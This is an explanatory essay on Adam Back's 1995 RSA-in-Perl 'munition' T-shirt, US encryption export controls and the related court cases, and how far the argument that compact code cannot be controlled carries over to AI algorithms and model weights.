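# The RSA-in-Perl "munition" T-shirt and the argument that compact code cannot be controlled

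## Encryption export controls and Adam Back's short RSA program

The RSA-in-Perl T-shirt, or "munition" T-shirt, dates from the mid-1990s and is printed with a few lines of working encryption software. Adam Back, a British cryptographer then at the University of Exeter, wrote the software and posted it on 9 March 1995 to the mailing list of the Cypherpunks, activists and programmers who promoted strong encryption as a protection against the state. US law at the time put encryption software on the same export list as tanks, and people wore the shirt to make the law look silly. People have since used the shirt to argue that if a controlled technology fits on a shirt, nobody can control code, and some now extend the argument to AI. The strength of that argument depends partly on what the law covered and what the program could do.

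Encryption turns readable text into text that only someone with the right key can read. In older systems, the same key encrypts and decrypts, so two people have to share a secret before they can write to each other safely. Public-key encryption avoids this by giving each person two keys, one published and one private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. RSA is a public-key method named after Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, who described it in 1977. Software Heritage, an archive of source code, lists email and banking data among RSA's uses.

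### Encryption on the Munitions List

The Arms Export Control Act lets the President draw up a United States Munitions List, and exporting anything on it requires a license. Until the end of 1996, the State Department applied the list to encryption software under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). In *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, one of the lawsuits over these rules, federal judge Charles Richey (1996) quoted the cryptography entry alongside those for tanks, radar and body armor to show how general the entries were. The entry relevant to Back's program, Category XIII(b)(1), covered cryptographic "software with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information".

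The Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1992) controlled encryption software according to what it could do. The program's length didn't matter, nor did whether the buyer abroad intended a civilian or military use. There were exceptions, for instance for cash machines and for software that only checks passwords or authenticates messages, but a program that encrypts any text you give it fits neither description.

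The government restricted encryption exports to protect its ability to eavesdrop. In *Brief for the Appellees*, the Justice Department lawyers Hunger, Holder and colleagues explained that the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, and that foreign targets could use encryption to prevent this. They also pointed out that listing a product did not ban its export. An exporter could apply for a license, and officials would consider who would use the product and for what.

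The legal definition of "export" was broad. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out its parts in *Memorandum and Order* (1996), in a suit by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein. One part covered sending or taking a listed item out of the country "in any manner", which the court thought appeared to include posting software on the Internet. Another covered disclosing technical data to a foreign person, aloud or by letting them see it, "whether in the United States or abroad". A foreign person was, roughly, anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. A conversation in a California office could therefore be an export, usually called a deemed export.

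The disclosure rule applied to technical data, meaning the information someone needs to design, make or use a listed item. Technical data in the public domain, such as material sold in bookshops or available in libraries, was exempt. Hunger and colleagues reported that the State Department considered encryption software itself a defense article, not technical data. On that reading, the exemption never applied to encryption software, however widely people had already published it.

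A willful violation could bring a fine of up to $1,000,000, up to ten years in prison, or both, as well as civil penalties of up to $500,000, according to the U.S. Code's *Control of arms exports and imports* (2009). This is a later version of the statute, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, gave the same maximum criminal penalties in its account of the Bernstein suit.

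When Back posted his program, prosecutors in California were investigating Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), over PGP's appearance on the Usenet discussion network in June 1991. Zimmermann's lawyer announced in a message to the Cypherpunks that prosecutors had closed the case in January 1996, after three years, without bringing charges or giving a reason (Dubois, 1996, *News Release*).

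### RSA in small numbers

Back and Finney's *Original version* (1995) contains Back's post and a reply from the same day by Hal Finney, an American programmer on the list. Back supplied several keys for testing, and the smallest is small enough to follow with a pocket calculator. He gave it in hexadecimal. In decimal, the public key is the exponent e = 17 and the modulus n = 3233, which is 61 × 53. The private key is the exponent d = 2753, used with the same modulus.

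To encrypt a number, you raise it to the power e, divide by n and keep the remainder. Decryption is the same operation with d in place of e. Computers represent a capital A as 65, so encrypting A means dividing 65^17 by 3233, which leaves a remainder of 2790. Decrypting it means dividing 2790^2753 by 3233, which leaves a remainder of 65.

Decryption recovers the original number because the product of the two exponents leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3120. The 3120 comes from subtracting 1 from each prime and multiplying the results, 60 × 52. The product of the exponents is 17 × 2753 = 46,801, which is 15 × 3120 + 1.

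Decryption works because of that remainder of 1. By Fermat's little theorem, the 60th power of any number not divisible by 61 leaves remainder 1 on division by 61. The same holds for the 52nd power and the prime 53. Since 3120 is a multiple of both 60 and 52, 65^3120 leaves remainder 1 on division by either prime, and therefore on division by their product, 3233. Encrypting and then decrypting raises 65 to the power 46,801, which is the same as multiplying 65 by 65^3120 fifteen times. Each of those multiplications leaves the remainder on division by 3233 unchanged, so the result is 65.

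Someone who knows only 17 and 3233 can find 2753 by first factoring 3233 into 61 and 53. With numbers this small, that takes seconds. RSA's security depends on the assumption that factoring large moduli is impractical. The online primer *mathematical guts of rsa encryption* notes that nobody has proved factoring to be hard.

### How the program works

Back's program was a header line and five lines of Perl, a scripting language that is very good at splitting up text. The program is nearly unreadable. Finney separated it into individual commands and commented on each one, and his explanation is still the best introduction to it.

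The user types -e or -d (encrypt or decrypt), then the exponent, then the modulus. Perl calculates a chunk size so that each piece of the message, read as a number, is smaller than the modulus. The chunk size is one character with the tiny key and 64 with the 512-bit key in Back's post.

Then comes the clever part. Perl writes the exponent in binary, where 17 is 10001, and runs two search-and-replace commands on it. Every 0 becomes `d*ln%` and every 1 becomes `d*ln%lm*ln%`. Perl puts a 1 at the front and a p at the end, and the number 17 has turned into this:

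`1d*ln%lm*ln%d*ln%d*ln%d*ln%d*ln%lm*ln%p`

That string is itself a program, written for dc, the Unix desk calculator. Dc keeps its numbers in a stack and works on whatever is on top. The letter d copies the top number and the asterisk multiplies the top two, so `d*` squares. `ln` fetches the modulus, `%` takes the remainder, `lm` fetches the message, and p prints the result. A 0 in the exponent therefore means "square", and a 1 means "square, then multiply by the message", with a division by n after every step. For the letter A it goes like this:

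| Digit of 17 | Calculation | Remainder | Power of 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 1 × 65 | 65 | 1 |
| 0 | 65² = 4225 | 992 | 2 |
| 0 | 992² = 984,064 | 1232 | 4 |
| 0 | 1232² = 1,517,824 | 1547 | 8 |
| 1 | 1547² leaves 789; 789 × 65 = 51,285 | 2790 | 17 |

Each squaring doubles the exponent and each extra multiplication adds one to it. This method, called square-and-multiply, builds the exponent 17 from its five binary digits. Perl then pads the answer with zeros to a fixed width and writes it out as raw bytes. Decryption works the same way with the exponent 2753, which has twelve binary digits, five of them ones.

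Dc could have done the whole calculation from a much shorter instruction to raise m to the power e and then take the remainder. Back (1997) explained in *using perl-rsa*, a message to the list, that he hadn't done this because dc would work out the full power before dividing. Even with the toy key, 2790^2753 has nearly 9,500 digits, and with a 512-bit private key the full power would have more digits than the universe has atoms. Taking the remainder at every step keeps the numbers small. Back reported usable speed at 512 bits, though slower than PGP.

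Finney called the program a "tour de force". He was most impressed that Back had turned the exponent into the code for its own exponentiation purely by editing text. Back's post also included a variant with a public key written into it, which he suggested putting at the bottom of an email so the recipient could save it, run it and send back an encrypted reply without having PGP.

### From five lines to two

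Back closed by asking for ways to make the code shorter, and people took him up on it for more than two years.

Much of the early saving came from small tricks. Travis Kuhn saved 14 characters by having Perl's command-line switches set the key variables, which replaced the command that read in the keys. Finney shortened the two replacement commands by four characters, and Chris Barker then merged them into one. At each binary digit, Barker's version multiplied the running result by the message raised to the power of that digit. Because any number to the power 0 is 1, a 0 digit changed nothing. The annotated copy in Packet Storm's *-export-a-crypto-system-sig -RSA-3-lines-PERL* (1999) credits Ken Pizzini with the step that made three lines possible. He had dc convert the exponent to binary, which saved 16 characters, and Back dropped the message that told users how to run the program.

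Back later rewrote the code so that dc did both the binary conversion and the exponentiation, which made most of these savings obsolete, including Barker's. The T-shirts carried a version from this period that was three lines long, not counting the header.

After months with no progress, Jay Lorch found a different way to cut the message into blocks. His method made encryption and decryption the same operation with a different key, so the program no longer needed a switch to tell them apart. Joey Hess worked out how to hide part of the dc code in the header line, and the program was now three lines, including the header.

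By August 1997 Back's email signature contained a two-line version of the program with no header. In the same message he showed a still shorter version by Pizzini, the author of GNU dc, the free version of the calculator. Pizzini's version was shorter partly because he had added an operator to dc that performs the whole modular exponentiation. Back said the feature was there "just for perl rsa".

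### What the short program leaves out

RSA needs exact arithmetic on numbers hundreds of digits long, and Back's lines contain no code for it and call dc instead. From the start, some people thought this was cheating. In *RSA in 5 lines of perl*, Back conceded the point "slightly" and answered that a lot of Unix systems had dc. According to his usage notes, *rsa details*, the versions that Sun supplied with its workstations didn't seem to work, and Sun users had to install GNU dc.

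Clifford Adams wrote a version without dc, also in five lines, which Back printed below his own in *Original version which started the trend*. It uses Perl's big-integer library, so it still relies on somebody else's code to handle the long numbers. This matters less to the argument about export than it might seem, because Perl and dc were general-purpose tools that people outside the United States already had. The five lines added the tiny step that turned those tools into an encryption program.

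A bigger gap is that the program cannot generate keys. It encrypts and decrypts with existing keys, but it has no way of finding the two large primes that a new key needs. In 1997 Back was telling users to make their keys in PGP, remove the password and extract the numbers with another script. Steve Reid wrote a separate key generator in Perl. *pgp-in-50-lines-of-perl* (Stewart, 2003) quotes an exchange in which Back recalled that it took 13 lines, which is still short but several times the length of the program on the shirt.

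The encryption itself also has a weakness, which Finney noticed within hours. The program adds no random padding to the message, so the same text under the same key always gives the same result. An attacker who suspects what a block contains can encrypt the guess with the public key and compare. The toy key offers no protection against this, because it encrypts each character in its own block. Every A becomes 2790, and 256 trial encryptions are enough to build a complete codebook. With a 512-bit key, the attacker has to guess up to 64 characters exactly. Finney thought that might be feasible for the last block, which can be short and may hold a predictable signature, but he did not consider the weakness a major hole. The mathematician John Cook, in *RSA munitions T-shirt*, calls the result "textbook RSA", as distinct from the refined form that software uses today.

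None of this would have helped a defendant much, because Category XIII(b)(1) covered software that could keep information secret, and this program could do that with a sensible key.

### Paper and telephones

Back jokingly asked how likely an "Amerikan" citizen was to be prosecuted under ITAR for using the program as an email signature. He was in England, so the risk fell on Americans who copied it, since every message they sent abroad would export encryption software. In a later appeal, *Please use this sig*, he thought it "exceedingly unlikely" that the government would pursue the hundreds of Americans who had already sent the signature, even after an official ruling against the program. Dubois was more cautious about export in general. He warned that the end of the Zimmermann case had not made it legal and that anyone who broke the law would probably be prosecuted.

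More seriously, Back asked in his post whether someone challenged by the authorities for exporting the code could answer that they might as well have written it on paper and mailed it, which would presumably be legal, or read it out over the phone.

The presumption was doubtful under the text of the rules. If the code was technical data, the Department of State regulations required a license to disclose it to foreign nationals in any medium, explicitly including telephone and correspondence. If it was a defense article, sending it abroad "in any manner" was an export. The regulations did let people travel abroad with technical data in their heads. If the code counted as technical data, an American who had memorized five lines of Perl could fly to London without a license, but would have needed one to recite them to a foreign national there.

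The State Department did treat code in a published book differently from the same code on a diskette. In March 1994 it told Philip Karn, a software engineer, that he could export Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which contained pages of source code, without a State Department license. When Karn asked about a diskette holding the same code, the department ruled that it was a defense article. Hunger and colleagues defended the distinction on the practical ground that computer-ready code is a significantly easier and more reliable basis for encryption than a printed page. That is a fair point for a long listing, which is slow to retype and can fail because of one wrong character. But Back's five-line program takes only a few minutes to type, and his post included a test message for checking the result.

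## The T-shirts and the government's rulings, 1995 to 2000

By August 1995 people could choose from three T-shirts printed with Back's program. Back (1995) listed the sellers in *Re: RSA/Perl Shirts*, a message to the Cypherpunks list, along with someone who planned to print a fourth version in Australia. Joel Furr of Durham, North Carolina, had taken orders in the US and Canada after another list member, Josh Osborne, prompted him. Don Henson also sold shirts in the US and Canada, through his online shop. Back had his own shirts printed in England and sold them at cost to what he called the "free world".

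All three shirts carried the program twice, as text and as a barcode, but their captions differed. Back copied out the captions that October in *Re: CJR returned to sender*, a thread about getting an official ruling on the shirt. Furr's read "This shirt is a munition", and Henson's had the same words with "Warning" above them. According to Back's own caption, the shirt "is classified as a munition", and nobody could export it from the United States or show it to a foreign national.

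Furr charged $12.36 including shipping. Henson charged $15.95 to $29.95 depending on size, gave a quarter of his US and Canadian profits to Phil Zimmermann's legal defense fund, and promised a refund to anyone arrested for wearing the shirt. He soon followed his ad of 15 August, *Over 350 RSA/Perl 'Munitions T-shirts' Shipped*, with *Over 500 'Munitions T-shirts' Shipped!*, which included comments from customers. One had put the shirt on and gone straight to the office of a visiting researcher from Russia. Another buyer wrote in *Munition (RSA) Tshirt Testimonial* (1995) that he had worn his twice in a week and nobody seemed impressed.

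Henson's ads also claimed that the US government had classified the shirt as a munition, which it had not. Back called this wording "clearly incorrect" and said that Henson changed it after Back corrected him. Back's own caption, which used the words "is classified", was not much more accurate. People have repeated the claim ever since. In June 2026, for example, Cook wrote that the shirt "was classified as munitions" because of the source code on it.

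In December 1995, Back's *BIO-MUNITION* reported that Richard White had the program tattooed on his forearm by his wife, a tattoo artist. Back suggested that White might now be a munition himself and unable to leave the country, but stressed the word "technically". He admitted that people on the list disagreed about whether the government would ever control a shirt, and about whether showing one to a foreigner inside the US broke any rule.

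### Books, disks and barcodes

The shirt had a barcode because the State Department had let Philip Karn export the book *Applied Cryptography* but not a disk of the same code. Robinson (1994), in *Request for Commodity Jurisdiction Determination*, cleared the book because it was in the public domain, but added that the decision did not cover the accompanying disks. Karn appealed the later ruling on his disk.

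Thomas McNamara, an assistant secretary of state, rejected the appeal in June 1995. In his letter (US State Department, 1995), he explained that the department controlled encryption software "because it can function to encrypt communications", whatever information it might also convey. Karn's files were only text, but a user could compile them into a working program "with little effort". Karn (2000) concluded on his website that the government had apparently decided foreigners can't type.

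Back believed that State had invented the distinction between printed and machine-readable code for Karn's disk, since he could find no basis for it in the ITAR text. He explained that the barcode was meant to provoke State into banning the shirt as a machine-readable copy of something freely available in print. Jeff Weinstein, a Netscape engineer quoted in *Re: CJR returned to sender* (1995), asked whether State would also reject the code on paper if it were printed in a font designed for scanners or in the magnetic ink used on checks.

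In September 1995 Ian Goldberg, who had received a free shirt for helping to find a security bug in Netscape, was wearing it around a student residence where half the people were not American. He asked the list whether this was illegal. Timothy May, a prominent Cypherpunk, replied in *Re: Munitions shirt (again)* (May, 1995) that it wasn't and that the talk of illegality was hype. He pointed out that foreigners could already read the algorithm in many books, and he didn't accept that the shirt was machine-readable in any plausible sense.

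Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, disagreed in the same thread the next day. Junger (1995) argued that ITAR prohibited disclosing encryption software to foreigners in any medium and did not contain the term "machine-readable". He concluded that Goldberg was breaking the rules, but thought it very unlikely that anyone would prosecute him.

The most popular part of the joke, that you became an arms dealer by walking past a tourist, was also the weakest legally. Junger's reading doesn't fit the government's own position, because the disclosure rule applied to technical data and State classed encryption software as a defense article. If State was right, mailing the shirt to London was an export, but letting a foreign student look at it in California probably wasn't. If State was wrong and the code was technical data, the wearer could at least argue that it was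 in the public domain.

May returned to the subject in October, writing that a shirt was at best comparable to a book and that a badly printed barcode was "just a joke, nothing more". He conceded that some books came close to being software. The MIT Press had published the source code of PGP, and MIT had dropped plans for an edition in a special scannable font because of possible export problems.

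Back replied that the shirt was "supposed to be" silly. He said the State Department was making inconsistent decisions that carried million-dollar fines, and he wanted a ruling that the press could laugh at. He argued that officials could frighten people with stories about PGP but would struggle to present a T-shirt as dangerous. If the objection was to fuzzy printing, he suggested, the program could go on a floppy disk, where it would take up less than one sector, and also be printed on the disk's label.

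May was wrong about the barcode on at least one shirt. In November, Merriman (1995) reported in *RSA T-shirt* that his had scanned with a hand-held reader after "a bit of fiddling", which saved him typing a few lines. May's point about books was much better, as the Commerce Department's rules later showed.

### The request for a ruling

Raph Levien, a programmer at Berkeley, drafted a commodity jurisdiction request (CJR) asking the State Department to decide whether the T-shirt fell under ITAR. Levien (1995) posted the draft to the list on 1 October in *CJR for perl-RSA t-shirt* and admitted copying it from Karn's request for the book.

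Levien asked for the 15-day review available to mass-market software. He argued that the shirt qualified because Furr had shipped several hundred and anyone able to type or scan could install the program. He described the shirt as "machine readable as well as machine washable" and stated under "special characteristics" that it had no radiation hardening or ballistic protection and reduced the wearer's infrared signature no more than any other black cotton T-shirt.

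Levien seriously argued that State should hand the shirt to the Commerce Department, which could let it go anywhere as publicly available technical data. But *Revised CJR* (1995), which he posted five days later, also made the shirt sound more like something State would want to control. It newly described the code as both "human- and machine-readable" and mentioned that it could easily handle keys well over 512 bits. Either ruling would have been useful to the activists. If State released the shirt, it would have to explain why Karn's disk was different, and if State controlled it, the activists would have their absurd ruling. Osborne hoped State would control the shirt, and Back agreed that this would make good publicity.

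On 25 October Levien reported that the envelope had come back unopened. It looked like a refusal, but it almost certainly wasn't one. Two days earlier Junger had spoken to Samuel Capino, the State Department official responsible, who had heard about a T-shirt request but evidently hadn't seen it. Capino later told Junger that the address was only for courier deliveries, and that the office had stopped accepting even those after the Oklahoma City bombing. (The address Levien copied out for the list also put Arlington, Virginia, in California.)

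The request eventually reached State, though how it got there is not recorded. On 29 November, Levien (1995), in *Response to ping re: CJR*, passed on a message from Capino that the department was working on an answer, which "the furlough", that month's government shutdown, had delayed. Four months later, State told Levien that it was waiting for the National Security Agency. Levien (1996), in *Re: Test case for RSA t-shirts*, concluded that the shirt's legal status was "murky" and warned people not to be surprised if State approved it once it stopped stalling.

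That is the last known news of the request, and no ruling on the shirt has come to light. The request for the printed PGP source code was also stuck. It had been waiting for about a year, and Zimmermann had heard informally that the NSA wanted to control the book while Commerce did not.

### What Commerce decided

At the end of 1996 President Clinton moved export control of commercial encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, under its Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Encryption software went from the Munitions List to Commerce's control list, under the number 5D002. Exporters still needed a license for every country except Canada.

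The new rules stated in writing how printed code would be treated, in a passage that Karn (1997) quoted to a mailing list in *Re: Machine readable form*. The EAR did not apply to a "printed book or other printed material setting forth encryption source code", but did apply to the same code in electronic form. Officials were still reviewing how to handle printed code that could be scanned.

The text on the T-shirt fits the phrase "other printed material" well enough, though nobody seems to have asked whether a T-shirt counts. From 1997, an American could therefore probably have mailed the text abroad without a license. It remained unclear whether the barcode was also exempt, and an email signature containing the same characters was controlled.

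Karn tried his disk again under the new rules and got the same result. Under Secretary William Reinsch gave the fullest defense of the policy in the US Department of Commerce's *Appeal of Commodity Classification G007075* (1997). He repeated the Justice Department's argument that code is easier to use and more reliable in electronic form than in print. He also rejected Karn's point that foreigners already had the software. The President had determined that exports could do harm even where comparable products were available abroad, and that the facts behind this were too secret for a court to review.

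The controlled programs on Karn's disk included one for the Vigenère cipher, which codebreakers had learned to solve in the nineteenth century.

In June 1997 Junger, who was suing the government for the right to post encryption programs on his course website, asked Commerce to classify several of them. One was a three-line version of Back's program. In *Developments in the Junger suit*, Junger (1997) reported that Commerce had ruled it subject to the export restrictions on encryption. This is the closest thing to the official ruling in the legend, but it came two years after the shirts, from a different department under different rules, and it covered the program rather than the shirt. Back (1997) replied in *Re: Developments in the Junger suit*, "Yay! It's officially non-exportable". A month later, in *Re: Exports and criminalizing crypto*, he claimed that people were exporting the program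 more than before, though he gave no numbers.

Commerce also released three programs for the one-time pad, two by Junger and one by Paul Leyland that was a single line of C. A one-time pad combines each byte of a message with a byte of a random key, and if the key stays secret and nobody uses it twice, no amount of computing can break it. So Commerce controlled RSA, which is breakable in principle, and released the one method that is provably unbreakable. Junger noted that it gave no explanation. There is a possible one: the two sides have to share a secret key as long as everything they will ever send, so few people can use the method, while RSA works between strangers. But the control was supposed to depend on whether software could keep information secret, and these programs could. (The courts later put the tally at four controlled programs out of five, which is hard to square with Junger's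 list.)

### Code as speech

Junger and Daniel Bernstein both argued that the rules violated the First Amendment. If source code is speech, requiring a government license before someone can publish it is a prior restraint, which US courts rarely allow.

Bernstein won at first. In December 1996, Patel (1996) held in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* that ITAR's licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint on speech about encryption, and in August 1997 she held the same of the Commerce rules. The rulings had little practical effect. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, her 1997 injunction protected only Bernstein and people who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program, and she suspended it pending appeal within about two weeks. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld her decision in 1999 but withdrew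 its opinion when it agreed to rehear the case. In April 2000 it sent the case back because the rules had changed.

Junger lost at first. In *Junger v. Daley*, Gwin (1998) accepted that programmers sometimes use source code to exchange ideas, but thought that people nearly always export it for what it does. Patel had compared code to recipes and manuals, which the First Amendment protects. Gwin answered that a recipe only instructs a cook, while source code "actually performs the function it describes". He also counted the rules' exemption for printed code in the government's favor.

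Gwin asked whether exporting code carried a message that onlookers would be likely to understand, as wearing a black armband did during the Vietnam War, to decide whether it was expressive enough to deserve protection. Junger's programs failed this test. Nobody ever took the shirt to court, but it would have had a much better chance because its caption, "This shirt is a munition", makes the protest clear even to people who can't read Perl.

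The Sixth Circuit reversed Gwin in 2000. In *Junger v. Daley*, Martin (2000) held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. He added that the government may regulate code because of what it does, and that national security can outweigh the speaker's interest. The court didn't decide whether national security outweighed Junger's interest. It returned the case to Gwin to consider whether Junger could still challenge the rules, which Commerce had just amended.

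Neither case established a right to export encryption code. In June 2000 Karn was pleased that two appeals courts had recognized source code as protected speech, but the Ninth Circuit had already withdrawn its opinion, and the Sixth Circuit's opinion did not strike down any regulations.

### Weak products and the January 2000 rules

The export rules could not stop Back's program from crossing the Atlantic as soon as he posted it. They worked much better on companies, because a business that sells software is easy to find, has something to lose, and can't ship a product to foreign customers in secret.

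The result was weak encryption in the products that Americans sold abroad. Weinstein (1996) wrote in *Re: Test case for RSA t-shirts* that, as he understood it, the quick review was open only to mass-market products with 40-bit ciphers and RSA keys of up to 512 bits. He was recalling a website he had skimmed, though his employer, Netscape, had good reason to know the rules. A 40-bit cipher has about 1.1 trillion possible keys, few enough for people with ordinary computers to try them all, as a 1995 attack on Netscape's export-grade encryption had shown. Stronger products needed individual approval. In early 1996 the phone technology company Qualcomm applied to send Karn's encryption code to its own office in Singapore, which had a staff of two, both US citizens. Karn (1996) reported in *NSA denies our (Qualcomm) 3DES license application* that the government refused.

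Back maintained that none of this held up free software, because somebody always exported it and a foreign site then offered copies. His example was Goldberg's disk encryption for Linux, which was on an Italian server as well as the one at Berkeley. But he acknowledged that American projects lost help from foreign programmers. Most people abroad would also never install Goldberg's driver or paste Perl into a terminal. They used whatever encryption came with their browser, which the export rules kept weak for years.

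The Commerce Department loosened the rules in stages. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998) eased exports to groups such as US subsidiaries, insurers, medical users and online merchants. *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) made the larger change on 14 January 2000. It let companies sell encryption of any strength to most private customers abroad after a one-time technical review. It also let anyone post publicly available source code online without a review, as long as they told the bureau where it was. The terms, which EFF (2000) reproduced, also let US companies send encryption to their foreign subsidiaries without a review, so Qualcomm could have sent it to its Singapore office.

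Business pressure, helped by the risk of losing in court, seems the most likely reason for the change, but the timing alone can't prove it, and it is hard to say how much each contributed. The Sixth Circuit's ruling can't have caused the change, because it came afterwards. The Bernstein case might have, since the government had lost at every stage and faced a rehearing, and changing the rules let it avoid a final judgment. Industry had been pushing for longer. EFF's *ITAR, AER, and Encryption Export Archive* lists a 1993 bill in Congress and an appeal that year from the Internet pioneer Vinton Cerf, and the 1998 exceptions look like a list of business customers. Foreign competition made the companies' case stronger, although Reinsch had dismissed it as a legal argument.

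The shirt was less effective as a protest. It drew some attention to the export rules, and a lawyer's column, *Roadside T Shirt*, used it to explain them to readers who might not have read an account of Category XIII(b)(1). But the protest was meant to get a ridiculous decision from the State Department, and the department never made one about the shirt. When Commerce did classify the program, it kept the controls in place for another two and a half years.

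## The argument applied to AI algorithms and model weights

The argument that people draw from the shirt has four steps:

1. The thing under control is information.
2. Copying information costs almost nothing.
3. One copy abroad is enough to defeat the control.
4. After that, the control burdens only people who obey the law.

The argument that compact code cannot be controlled fit Back's program well, since anyone could forward it and the first copy was already abroad. The argument is harder to apply to AI, which involves both algorithms and model weights. The basic algorithms are short and public. The weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run, can take up hundreds of gigabytes, and the companies with the strongest models keep theirs secret.

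### From encryption to AI

In early 2024 the Commerce Department asked for opinions on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (Castro, 2024) was the response from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Castro called the old encryption controls "impractical", because bad actors got the software anyway, and "counterproductive", because they hurt American users and businesses. He wanted the government to target specific harmful uses of AI instead, and thought it could do little about open models from abroad. His claim that the controls were counterproductive has better support than his claim that they were impractical, because many criminals presumably used the weak encryption in exported American products without looking for anything stronger.

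The security engineer Alec Muffett argues in *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless* that protecting weights will become less important as models improve. He compares weights to the source code of the Unix operating system, to cryptography, and to copied music and films, and considers Unix the closest match. AT&T licensed the Unix code to universities under strict terms, but people largely ignored the terms and passed copies around for about twenty years.

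But by Muffett's own account, Linux, a free replacement, displaced Unix. That is an example of competition more than copying, and a company could lose the same way even if it guarded its weights perfectly. His advice to give everything away and keep innovating faster than everyone else might be a good way to win a market, but it doesn't help someone who is worried about what criminals will do with the model.

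Neither Castro's comment nor Muffett's essay mentions the T-shirt. Corgea, a software security company, mentioned it in a 2026 blog post about the US government's brief restrictions on two Anthropic models that June. Corgea argued that attackers "were never going to be the ones filing for the export license" and repeated a version of the legend in which wearing the shirt through an airport was technically exporting a weapon. Classified Comics' *How a bug-fix became a weapon*, an anonymous web page about the same restrictions, gives the more familiar version, that the shirt "was, legally, a munition".

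Corgea concedes that a model running on its owner's servers has "a real chokepoint", so a restriction is easier to enforce than it was for encryption. This undercuts the line about license applications, because an attacker who ignores the law still needs the weights or an account, and the owner can refuse both. But export law is hard to apply to this kind of access. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* accepts that the government can control intangible code, but points out that the rules deal with transfers of a particular item. It is much less clear what is exported when a foreign customer uses a model on an American server.

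### Two hundred lines of Python

The argument about algorithms now has an example similar to the RSA T-shirt. In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published 200 lines of Python that train and run a GPT, the type of model behind ChatGPT. In *microgpt*, he called the code an art project and noted that it "breaks perfectly across 3 columns", but he didn't mention export controls.

The program starts with 32,033 names and a model whose 4,192 parameters, or weights, are set at random. It takes one name at a time and uses the model to predict each character from the ones before it. Then it works out whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would have made the right characters more likely, and adjusts the parameter in that direction. After 1,000 names, it stops training and uses the model to generate names.

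Karpathy tracks progress with the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct character. There are 27 possibilities, the 26 letters and a marker for the start or end of a name, so random guessing gives a loss of −ln(1/27), or about 3.3. Training lowers the loss to about 2.37, roughly equivalent to guessing at random among 11 characters instead of 27. Training takes about a minute on Karpathy's MacBook. The model's output includes anna, a real name, and kamon, karai and vialan, which could pass for names.

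Karpathy correctly says that his *microgpt.py* (2026) contains the whole algorithm and that "everything else is just efficiency". In one respect it is more complete than Back's program, because it imports only three modules, all of which come with Python, while Back's program needed dc for its arithmetic.

But efficiency is most of what makes a model worth controlling. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each character, so training microgpt takes under 200 million. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates 5.8 × 10^24 operations for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model from January 2026. At the speed it trained microgpt, the MacBook would need around 60 billion years to train Kimi K2.5.

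Companies do this in months with thousands of specialized chips. They also need trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of carefully filtered text, and a second round of training to turn the resulting text predictor into an assistant. Karpathy warns that one wrong detail at this scale can waste millions of dollars' worth of computing.

Back's RSA program, by contrast, was both short and useful. It did the whole calculation on an ordinary computer, and anyone who typed it in could encrypt a message straight away. RSA's closest equivalent to model weights is the key, which a home computer running PGP could generate in minutes.

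People who worried about AI a decade ago expected it to be more like RSA. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls objecting to OpenAI's 2016 plan to be open because he and others assumed AI would consist of "algorithms that could simply leak". Anyone with a copy could then have run their own leading lab. In practice, he argues, people who download a model can use it but can't build a better one.

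Algorithms can still be worth keeping secret. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, written for the think tank CNAS, Withers (2024) pointed out that Google and OpenAI had published the main ideas behind language models, but that the leading companies stopped giving details around the time of GPT-4. He thought that training methods could matter for longer than any one set of weights. Leading Chinese labs, for example, had used the design and training process of Meta's Llama to train models about as good. A technique that halves the cost of a training run might well be short enough to print on a shirt, but it would be valuable only to those with enough chips to use it, such as a company with ten thousand.

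### Half a billion shirts

Model weights have the opposite problem, because they give you a capable model but are too large to print. Back's program is about 250 bytes. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, which would take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, about 2.7 billion times as much. Kimi K3, which the Chinese startup Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Moonshot stores most of them in about half a byte each, and a user's hardware guide on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* download page puts the total at 1.56 terabytes.

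The table assumes 3,000 characters per shirt, with the weights in hexadecimal, which takes two characters per byte.

| | Size | Shirts | Time at 1 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back's program (as text) | 250 bytes | 1 | 2 microseconds |
| microgpt's weights, at one byte each | 4.2 kilobytes | 3 | 34 microseconds |
| 671-billion-parameter model | 671 gigabytes | about 450 million | 90 minutes |
| Kimi K3 | 1.56 terabytes | about 1 billion | 3.5 hours |

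Rozenshtein (2024) argued in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the reasoning of the court decisions on source code doesn't extend to weights. Programmers read source code to see how something works, but not even an expert can read billions of numbers that way. Muffett answered with one line in a post of the same title, predicting that people would print weights on T-shirts by 2026.

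With microgpt, three shirts would have been enough to prove him right. Rozenshtein might have accepted the shirts as speech, because he made an exception for people who distribute weights mainly to protest regulation. He added that the government could still win such a case if it had an important reason unrelated to suppressing speech.

Once a file is online, its length hardly matters. After the weights of Meta's first Llama model leaked in 2023, the scientist Michael Nielsen saw a flyer on a San Francisco street pole with a QR code for downloading them, according to Muffett's *Michael Nielsen*. Unlike the shirt's barcode, the QR code held only an address, which was enough because somebody was hosting a copy.

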